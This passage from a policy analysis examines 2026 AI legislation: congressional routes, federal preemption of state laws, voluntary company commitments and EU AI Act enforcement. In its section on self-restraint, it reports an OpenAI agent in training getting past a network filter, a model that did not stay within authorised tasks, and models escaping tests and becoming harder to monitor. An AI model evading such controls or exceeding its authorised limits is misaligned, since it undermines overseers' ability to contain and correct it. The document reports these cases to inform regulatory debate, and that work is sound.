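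Committees in other countries also lack the power to enact what they recommend. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in 2026. The British government normally responds to such reports within two months, but it need not accept their recommendations, and it controls most of the time for debating bills. In Australia, where parliamentarians held a hearing on AI in October 2026, a committee can question witnesses and publish findings, but a bill the government opposes seldom passes the lower house.

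### Lobbying and campaign money

Members without enough expert staff often learn about a bill from lobbyists, who supply analysis, witnesses and suggested wording. Much of this is useful, and AI companies know the subject, but a member with nobody to check it may not notice what a company has left out. In December 2025 House Democrats set up a commission to develop expertise "in partnership with the innovation community", among others, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI and Innovation* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025). *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (Sludge, 2025) objected that its leaders were among the House Democrats with the closest ties to the industry. Even so, in June the co-chairs rejected the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which two technology trade groups supported, as a basis for "productive dialogue".

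Money from outside groups may influence members more through fear than through gratitude. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on an election as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, an industry group that opposes strict regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. If it spends $10 million on advertisements against one supporter of regulation, other members may worry that they will be targeted next. Groups on the other side also receive large donations, including $20 million that Anthropic gave in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

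The 2026 results suggest that this spending has limits. Industry groups spent tens of millions of dollars, but they mostly backed candidates in one-sided races and sometimes cancelled each other out, according to Hindustan Times. Backing likely winners makes a group look powerful and wins it friends, but it changes few results. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that two days after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked the Democratic leaders to choose committee chairs who refuse money from industry super PACs. The groups had good reason to focus on chairs, since one chair can stop a bill that hundreds of members support.

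### Expiry dates

When a law has an expiry date, the people who want to keep it have to find the votes, whereas under a permanent law anyone who wants a change has to find them. For this reason, Trahan wanted the June draft's limits on state AI laws to end in December 2029. She told Hendrix that the date would be a "forcing function", and contrasted it with Section 230, which Congress has never had to reconsider as a whole since passing it in 1996.

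A deadline of this kind changed American surveillance law. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government temporary powers to obtain business records, which the NSA used to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress renewed the powers several times without stopping the mass collection. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, made the programme public. When the powers came up for renewal in 2015, the Senate could not agree and they lapsed. Within two days Congress restored them without the mass collection. The expiry date forced a vote each time, but members used that vote to end the mass collection only once they knew what the agency was doing.

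An expiry date can also end a law that almost everyone supports. The Department of Homeland Security used to inspect the defences of high-risk chemical plants against terrorists, under a programme that Congress had to renew. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but one senator objected to passing the renewal quickly, and the inspections stopped. A safety law for frontier models could end the same way. Expiry dates are better suited to provisions that people should have to keep justifying, such as emergency powers or limits on the states, than to a basic duty to report incidents.

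### What voters asked for

Most Americans want more AI regulation than Congress has provided. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans. In November, 56 per cent of voters said in an exit poll for NBC News that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The share was 65 per cent among Democrats and 39 per cent among Republicans, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

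Neither poll shows how many people want a law on catastrophic risk. The Annenberg question did not offer a particular rule, and someone worried about deepfakes or jobs could give the same answer as someone worried about extinction. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, which many voters dislike because of their effect on electricity bills. The gap between the parties also matters in the Senate. Most Republicans think there has been too little regulation, but fewer say the issue influenced their vote much, so a Republican senator who votes against an AI bill may lose little support.

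### What the new majorities can pass

From January, Democrats will choose every committee chair, but they will still need Republican votes to get most bills through the Senate, and President Trump can veto them.

| Route | Votes needed in the Senate | President's signature | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | 60 to close debate | Needed | Any kind of rule |
| Budget reconciliation | Simple majority | Needed | Taxes and spending, but very little regulation |
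| Amendment to the yearly defence bill | Usually 60 | Needed, but a veto would also stop the defence bill | Any rule the negotiators accept |
| Override of a veto | 67 if everyone votes, with 290 in the House | Not needed | Enacts the bill he rejected |
| Hearings and subpoenas | None in the full Senate | Not needed | Evidence and publicity, but no new rule |

Reconciliation is a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills without 60 votes. Democrats could use it to give CAISI more money, but probably not to require audits, because Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental.

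The defence bill is more promising. Congress passes one every year, and presidents dislike rejecting it. When Trump vetoed it in December 2020, Congress overrode him within days. In November 2026 members of both parties were trying to add chip export limits to the current bill, and both Johnson and Jeffries supported including some. A reporting duty for frontier developers could follow the same route in 2027 if its supporters presented it as a matter of national security, citing the summer's cyberattacks.

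Trump might also sign some bills willingly. He has spoken in favour of kill switches. Lieu, newly elected to the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, wants to pass a law requiring them before the present Congress ends. The six companies that signed the White House accord have already promised outside evaluation, so a statute requiring it would add little to their obligations. Senator Blumenthal complained at Hawley's hearing that companies could stop being "morally bound", and a law would remove that option. But the president has described himself as "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", and his June order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

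President Trump has backed down before when he had no chance of stopping a bill. He resisted the release of the Epstein files for months, but signed the bill requiring it in November 2025, after the House had passed it by 427 votes to 1 and no senator had objected. An AI bill would need similar support to put him in the same position. Liability for reckless developers, which Hawley supports, and incident reporting, which OpenAI says it wants, are the measures most likely to win Republican votes. A power to refuse the release of AI systems would attract far fewer.

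Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party divided in June between compromise and sweeping regulation. The election brought in members who favor sweeping regulation, including a new Michigan senator who wants to ban superintelligence. Democrats can lose about 40 of their own members in the House and still pass a bill without Republican help, but they have no votes to spare in the Senate. Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act may win over Democrats who disliked the first version, but she will eventually need Republican senators as well.

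## Whether states may act before Congress does

Even legislators who agree on a duty such as a yearly audit may disagree about whether states can demand more. A federal statute can displace state law, which is called preemption. AI companies and the Trump administration want a federal law that replaces state rules with a single national one. Many legislators refuse to give up state rules for a weaker federal one. Companies accept federal duties partly because the same law would free them from state ones, so a bill's sponsor loses support whether or not the bill includes preemption.

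### The case for one rule

Developers train the same model for every state, so a state law on how they test their models affects people everywhere, including people who cannot vote in that state. This is a valid complaint even if the law is a good one. Representatives Evans and Langworthy made it about New York's RAISE Act, arguing in a letter quoted by S&P Global that the act positions the state as a "de facto national regulator".

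Complying with differing duties also takes money and attention. A developer can meet both California's 15-day deadline for incident reports and New York's 72-hour one by keeping to the shorter, but its lawyers must work out what each state counts as an incident while its engineers are still trying to contain the damage. Contradictory duties are worse. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, he pointed to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that small businesses would bear especially heavy costs and that some services might withdraw from the most difficult states.

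CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Federal taxes have taken about 17 per cent of national income in recent years. At that rate, the country would have to earn roughly $3.3 trillion more over the period to produce the extra revenue. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and no independent estimate supports it.

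Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, counted 145 enacted, according to S&P Global. CCIA counted before the year was over, which may explain some of the difference. The number of bills introduced is a poor measure of the burden on companies, since nearly nine in ten had not become law. Even the number enacted exaggerates the burden on frontier developers, because it includes laws on subjects such as deepfakes. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and these have much in common.

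Companies would struggle to persuade a court that a state law is invalid merely because it affects the whole country. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states. Congress could still decide differently, so companies that object to one state governing the rest would do better to take that complaint to Congress than to the courts.

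### The case for state action

The simplest argument for state AI laws is that Congress has not passed its own. In late September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. If states had waited for Congress, no American frontier developer would have a legal duty to publish a safety framework.

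States can also try different designs. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the December panel that states are "laboratories of democracy". Illinois, Connecticut and California already take different approaches to audits, and in a few years Congress could see which approach had attracted competent auditors and produced useful reports. Congress would learn less about which one made AI safer, because a developer that improves its safeguards to satisfy Illinois will probably use them everywhere, leaving no state without them for comparison.

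Supporters of state laws also fear that Congress would replace them with federal requirements that are never carried out. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, for example, limits on the states would begin on enactment, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and hire their first auditor. California has required developers to publish a framework since January 2026, but under the Act a developer could in theory take its framework down and have no legal duty to replace it for months. If the new Under Secretary licensed no verification organisations, nobody could assess the largest developers, and the states could not order a substitute.

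The text before the U.S. House would give the states some protection by letting their attorneys general sue developers that break the federal rules. But while the U.S. attorney general was suing a developer over a violation, no state could sue that developer over the same violation, and any state case already under way would have to stop. A lenient administration could therefore take over a case and settle it for a small penalty.

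State laws also give companies a reason to help pass a federal law, and that reason disappears if Congress preempts state laws before writing its own rules. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to create a federal framework for AI and to prohibit preemption, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

### Attempts to stop the states

In June 2025 Senator Cruz tried to insert a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget reconciliation bill, without offering federal safety rules in exchange. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise with Senator Blackburn collapsed.

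Republicans next tried to block state AI laws through the yearly defence bill. In November President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", but some in his party wanted states to keep the power to protect children and prevent fraud. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes how this attempt failed too.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out (quoted in Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order therefore told federal agencies to put pressure on the states through lawsuits, grants and their own rules. Jung (2026) reported in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that most of the agencies were behind schedule by late June 2026.

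| Agency | Instruction | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Form a task force to challenge state AI laws | Formed it on 9 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March and deny those states some broadband money | Had published neither the list nor the funding conditions by 22 June |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state laws | Was waiting in June for the Commerce Department's list |
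| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal law on deception overrides state AI laws | Missed its March deadline, then asked for comments on a proposed statement on 1 July |

The threat to withhold broadband money could hurt poor and rural states, but its legal basis is doubtful. The order denies states the money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The Supreme Court has long held that Congress must clearly state the conditions on a grant, and Congress did not make broadband grants depend on a state's AI laws.

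The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement says a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have to defer to the commission on that question.

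The lawsuits have had mixed results. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's law, which dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Within three days a court blocked enforcement, but no court decided whether the law was valid. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement. The administration got much of what it wanted, although Colorado had already postponed the law once because of doubts within the state.

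xAI also sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department supported the company, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. On 4 September the court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed. The judge relied mainly on the company's delay in suing, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so the decision tells other states little about whether their laws are constitutional. Neither case concerned a frontier safety law.

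The White House had more success with a letter in February, when it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier safety bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to reintroduce the bill.

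### What section 9(b) would stop

The House draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. The Washington Examiner reported that it would leave the three existing state frontier laws alone, but lawyers thought it could displace them all, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the clause to challenge state laws in court. Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt the states.

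The FRONTIER Act narrowed the subject of the ban but dropped the three-year limit. Under section 9(b), states could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people who use AI, their protections for children and control of their own purchases.

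California might argue that its law imposes no "new" obligations because it was in force before the federal one. But section 9(b) also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, and the July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets. A court would probably have to settle the question unless Congress reworded the provision.

The ban on state laws in section 9(b) also covers more developers than the federal duties do. The duties apply only to frontier developers, while the ban protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A state could not require incident reports from the maker of a small but dangerous biological model, even though the FRONTIER Act would not require them either. Limiting the ban to developers with federal duties would close this gap.

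The clause also leaves some strict state laws possible. Whistleblower protection is not one of its three areas, so California could keep that part of its law. The clause also does not mention requiring developers to remain able to shut a model down, as SB 1047 would have done. A developer could still argue that such a requirement conflicted with the federal law as a whole, but section 9(b) alone would not clearly forbid it.

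### A ceiling and a floor

A federal ceiling bars states from requiring more than the federal rule does, while a floor lets them require more but not less. Section 9(b) as introduced is a ceiling in the three areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan released a summary that turns it into a floor. The table applies both versions to the yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028.

| If federal law required an audit | Under a ceiling | Under a floor |
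|---|---|---|
| Every three years | One audit every three years; Illinois cannot ask for more | Illinois's yearly audit continues |
| Every year, as in the FRONTIER Act | The federal audit only | Illinois's audit continues only if it is stricter in some other way |
| Twice a year | Two audits a year | Two audits a year; Illinois's weaker rule gives way |

If the federal rule is strong, the choice between making it a floor or a ceiling makes little difference at first. The choice becomes important if Congress later weakens the rule or fails to update it, because Illinois could then protect its residents only under a floor.

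A federal floor would still leave companies with different rules in different states. Because an audit examines the developer as a whole, the strictest state would in effect set the standard for the country, which is what Evans and Langworthy object to. People may also disagree about which rule is stricter. Suppose Illinois required a yearly check that a company follows its own framework, and Congress required a check every two years that the framework is good enough. The Illinois check would be more frequent but less searching. A statute could name an official to decide such cases in advance; otherwise companies and states would have to ask the courts.

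### What each side might accept

In July Trahan praised the FRONTIER Act for giving developers "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). After the election she needed the votes of Democrats who would not weaken state laws. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not accepted the changes.

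Both sides have nevertheless moved a little. Schruers said at the December panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that a harmonised national approach is what matters. Anthropic has argued that courts should read any preemption clause narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the states. On the other side, EPIC's president, Alan Butler, said Congress should match the strongest state protections, and courts could then resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law in the ordinary way. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

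These positions leave room for a compromise in which Congress adopts the strictest existing state duties and limits further state rules only where they concern catastrophic risk. That would still leave a dispute over who may tighten the rules later. An expiry date on the limits would help, though Fiefia objects even to a three-year ban because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Congress could also delay preempting each state duty until the matching federal duty took effect, so that developers were always subject to one or the other.

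American law on car emissions is another model. Congress generally bars states from setting their own standards for new cars, but since 1967 it has let California seek permission for stricter ones, and since 1977 it has let other states copy them. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards instead of fifty. In 2025, however, Congress and President Trump cancelled several of California's permissions.

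By 2 December, the year-end session had not changed the law on preemption. Fiefia and Butler did not expect a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Schruers questioned how comprehensive any law would be. Democrats had won full control of six more state governments, where they can pass AI laws without Republican votes.

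## What voluntary promises and binding rules have done so far

Opponents of new laws expect AI companies to restrain themselves, because a company that causes a disaster may lose its customers or go out of business. Supporters of binding rules expect companies to drop that restraint once it becomes expensive. Developers have been making safety promises to governments since 2023 and have had duties under European law since August 2025, so both predictions can now be compared with what companies did.

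### What companies promised governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to President Biden's White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models before release, protect model weights from theft and publish what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that the companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

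The paper graded 16 signatories on their public disclosures, and the average score was 53 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten averaged 40.7 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights but keep the details secret, because publishing them would help thieves.

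The gap between the two groups suggests that companies are more likely to keep their promises when outsiders are watching. Journalists and officials pay close attention to the safety practices of the forum's members and much less to those of the other ten. But some of the ten build few advanced models, so certain promises were less relevant to them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments obtained a more demanding promise. Twenty companies eventually agreed to publish safety frameworks stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level. Publishing a framework is the easiest part to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers'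 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) identifies 12 companies with frameworks and six without, but lists the other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, in neither group.

Stelling and colleagues work for or with SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. They graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 on a criterion it did not mention, 25 if it partly addressed it, and 100 if it met the highest standard. Firm wording such as "we will" earned a higher score than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The table gives the scores of six well-known companies as percentages.

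| What was graded | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | xAI | Median of all 12 companies | Best existing provision on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26 | 32 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 22 | 16 | 47 |
| Analysing risks | 21 | 28 | 27 | 21 | 13 | 21 | 17 | 39 |
| Reducing risks | 41 | 38 | 20 | 27 | 28 | 5 | 21 | 54 |
| Governance | 49 | 35 | 15 | 12 | 25 | 16 | 20 | 75 |
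| Overall | 34 | 33 | 21 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 18 | 54 |

The scores are low partly because the standard is high. Aviation has had decades to develop its practices, and the graders call their benchmark aspirational. The last column is a fairer test because it uses only provisions that at least one AI company has already adopted. A company that copied the best of them would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is evidence against Amodei's claim that competitors copy good practice without being forced to, although many of the frameworks were less than a year old.

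The grades also rate companies' documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its document says. As Stelling and colleagues note, xAI promised to share the results of its evaluations and then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. An earlier draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber capabilities in July 2025, and the final version of the framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. The graders also disclose a possible conflict of interest. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent.

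### When restraint became expensive

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the highest-scoring framework. Since 2023 it had committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for the dangers of its models. A new version without that commitment took effect on 24 February 2026, after the grading had ended. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

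Supporters of binding rules had predicted this. Anthropic's reasoning may have been sincere, because a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But if that reasoning is right, nobody can rely on any company's promise to stop while its rivals are close behind, and only an agreement or a law that binds all of them would change this.

Yet six months later, companies stopped some of their work without a statute ordering them to. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models it was preparing for release. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's account from September 2026, says the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities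 and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI went further after 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The company suspended other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

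The shelved release is the best evidence for self-restraint, because OpenAI gave up sales of a planned product based on its own tests. The August pauses are weaker evidence, because they followed a breach that had already made headlines, and OpenAI began releasing the original Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the delayed run. The companies also faced some legal pressure. Victims could sue, members of Congress were asking questions, and the European Commission had gained new powers on 2 August. The Commission sent its first questions after OpenAI had announced its pause, so the questions did not cause the pause, though OpenAI may have expected them.

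### What European law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds a set threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These risks include help with weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

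A Code of Practice sets out the details. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of these models, and normally to let independent outsiders evaluate them. It must send a first incident report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

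Companies may choose whether to sign the EU code of practice, but the AI Act binds them either way. A provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reports that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

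Mistral, a French developer, was one of the companies that had not published the framework they promised in Seoul. Because it signed the Code, it has a binding duty to give the AI Office a framework if it has a model with systemic risk, but the public may not get to read it in full.

Gardhouse and colleagues worry that the Act still leaves too much to the industry, since companies have wide discretion in applying the Code and help set the technical standards. A company writes its own framework, as in California, and also does much of its own assessment.

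### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission could not enforce the duties during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

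| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | Enforcement powers begin |
| 10 August | Rules on inspecting models and on proceedings that may end in a fine come into force |
| Late August | First formal requests for information |
| 9 October | Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, meets about loss of control |
| 6 November | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |

The European Commission's first requests for information under the EU AI Act came in two sets. One asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first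 requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably right because his firm represents AI providers in such dealings. A company that sends incorrect or misleading information can be fined for that alone.

All the leading developers answered, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

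In its November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If OpenAI or Anthropic changed its practices after the incidents, its answers may explain why, which would be evidence of whether the law had any influence.

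Virkkunen spoke in November of investigations as a possible next step, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) overstated the situation when it described the Commission as investigating the two companies. No fine or formal proceeding against a developer under these rules had been reported by early December. A separate ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. The Commission wrote to Google, Apple and Meta about such apps that day, but under a different law on online platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

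If the Commission acts on the summer's attacks, it will first have to show that the Act covers them. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the European market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

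Under the official's reading, the Commission could punish an escape but would have much less power to prevent one, because the duty to contain a model would begin only after containment had failed. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but lawmakers wrote that phrase with planned trials in mind. A company could argue that it never planned to test anything on Hugging Face, and no court has yet decided the question.

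The AI Office also has few staff. It had about 140 earlier in 2026, including 40 working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Three European campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders in November to enforce the rules fully. By Uuk's account of their letter, they think the heaviest duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and they want officials to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

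Virkkunen said that AI companies' warnings about danger might be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The European Commission, where she serves, now has the power to keep such a system off the European market, but so far it has only asked companies for information.

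### California and South Korea

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, although it already had its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Stelling and colleagues considered more comprehensive. The timing suggests that the law led Anthropic to publish the second document, but is not evidence that the law made the company more careful.

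In February the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own aims, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It told Fortune that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Under SB 53 the state could seek a penalty, whereas under a purely voluntary framework only OpenAI's reputation would have been at stake. A court would still have to interpret the framework, which OpenAI wrote itself.

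Outsiders cannot yet judge how well incident reporting works in California. Developers send their reports to the state's emergency services office, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. The office must publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. His subpoena to OpenAI in the autumn is not an accusation, but it could produce evidence for a lawsuit.

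South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and it requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country. If a system was trained with at least 10^26 operations and meets several other conditions, its developer must also assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and monitor safety incidents. Officials reportedly said at the start that no existing model met all the conditions. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the absence of penalties in 2026 is not evidence of whether companies obeyed.

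The three laws also carry very different penalties. The last column shows how long a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would take to take in the amount of each law's maximum fine.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
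| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won, about $20,000 | About half a minute |

A company that puts profit first would not delay an important model by a day to avoid a $1 million fine, but it might to avoid being shut out of the European market. Most companies have other reasons to obey the law, such as the views of their staff and investors, but these are also reasons to keep a voluntary promise.

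Few other countries can add to the evidence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, where no frontier developer is based. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and only the EU required developers to evaluate their models.

### What would tell the two predictions apart

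The record so far fits neither prediction completely. Companies have kept promises to publish documents better than promises that could make them lose their lead, yet OpenAI shelved a valuable product without being ordered to. Binding rules have produced reports and answers, but no regulator is known to have stopped a frontier model. The laws are very new and cover the same few companies that made the promises. No similar group of developers is free of both, so when a company complies, nobody can tell whether it would have done the same anyway.

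The European requests about training data allow a rough comparison of compliance before and after enforcement began. The duty to publish a summary of training data took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations for the first year, and more than 30 companies still had no detailed summary when that year ended. If most of them publish one within a few months of receiving the request, enforcement will be the most likely explanation. Some of these companies may not have broken the law, because the Act gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty took effect.

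Other observations would be more informative about safety itself.

| Observation | What it would suggest | Nearest case so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company delays a release it wanted because a regulator required it | Law restrains companies | The Commission's requests for information, which delayed no known release |
| A company holds back a profitable model before any incident or official pressure | Companies can restrain themselves | GPT-6.1 Astra, though OpenAI shelved it after a summer of incidents |
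| A company abandons a promise when a rival catches up | Promises fail under competition | Anthropic's change of policy |
| A company leaves a market because of its rules | The rules have a real cost, and the company would not accept them voluntarily | Meta's decision in 2024 to withhold some models from the EU, mainly over privacy law |

If a company withdrew a model from Europe but sold it unchanged elsewhere, European law would have protected Europeans from some uses of the model, but not from an AI agent that attacked them from a server in another country.

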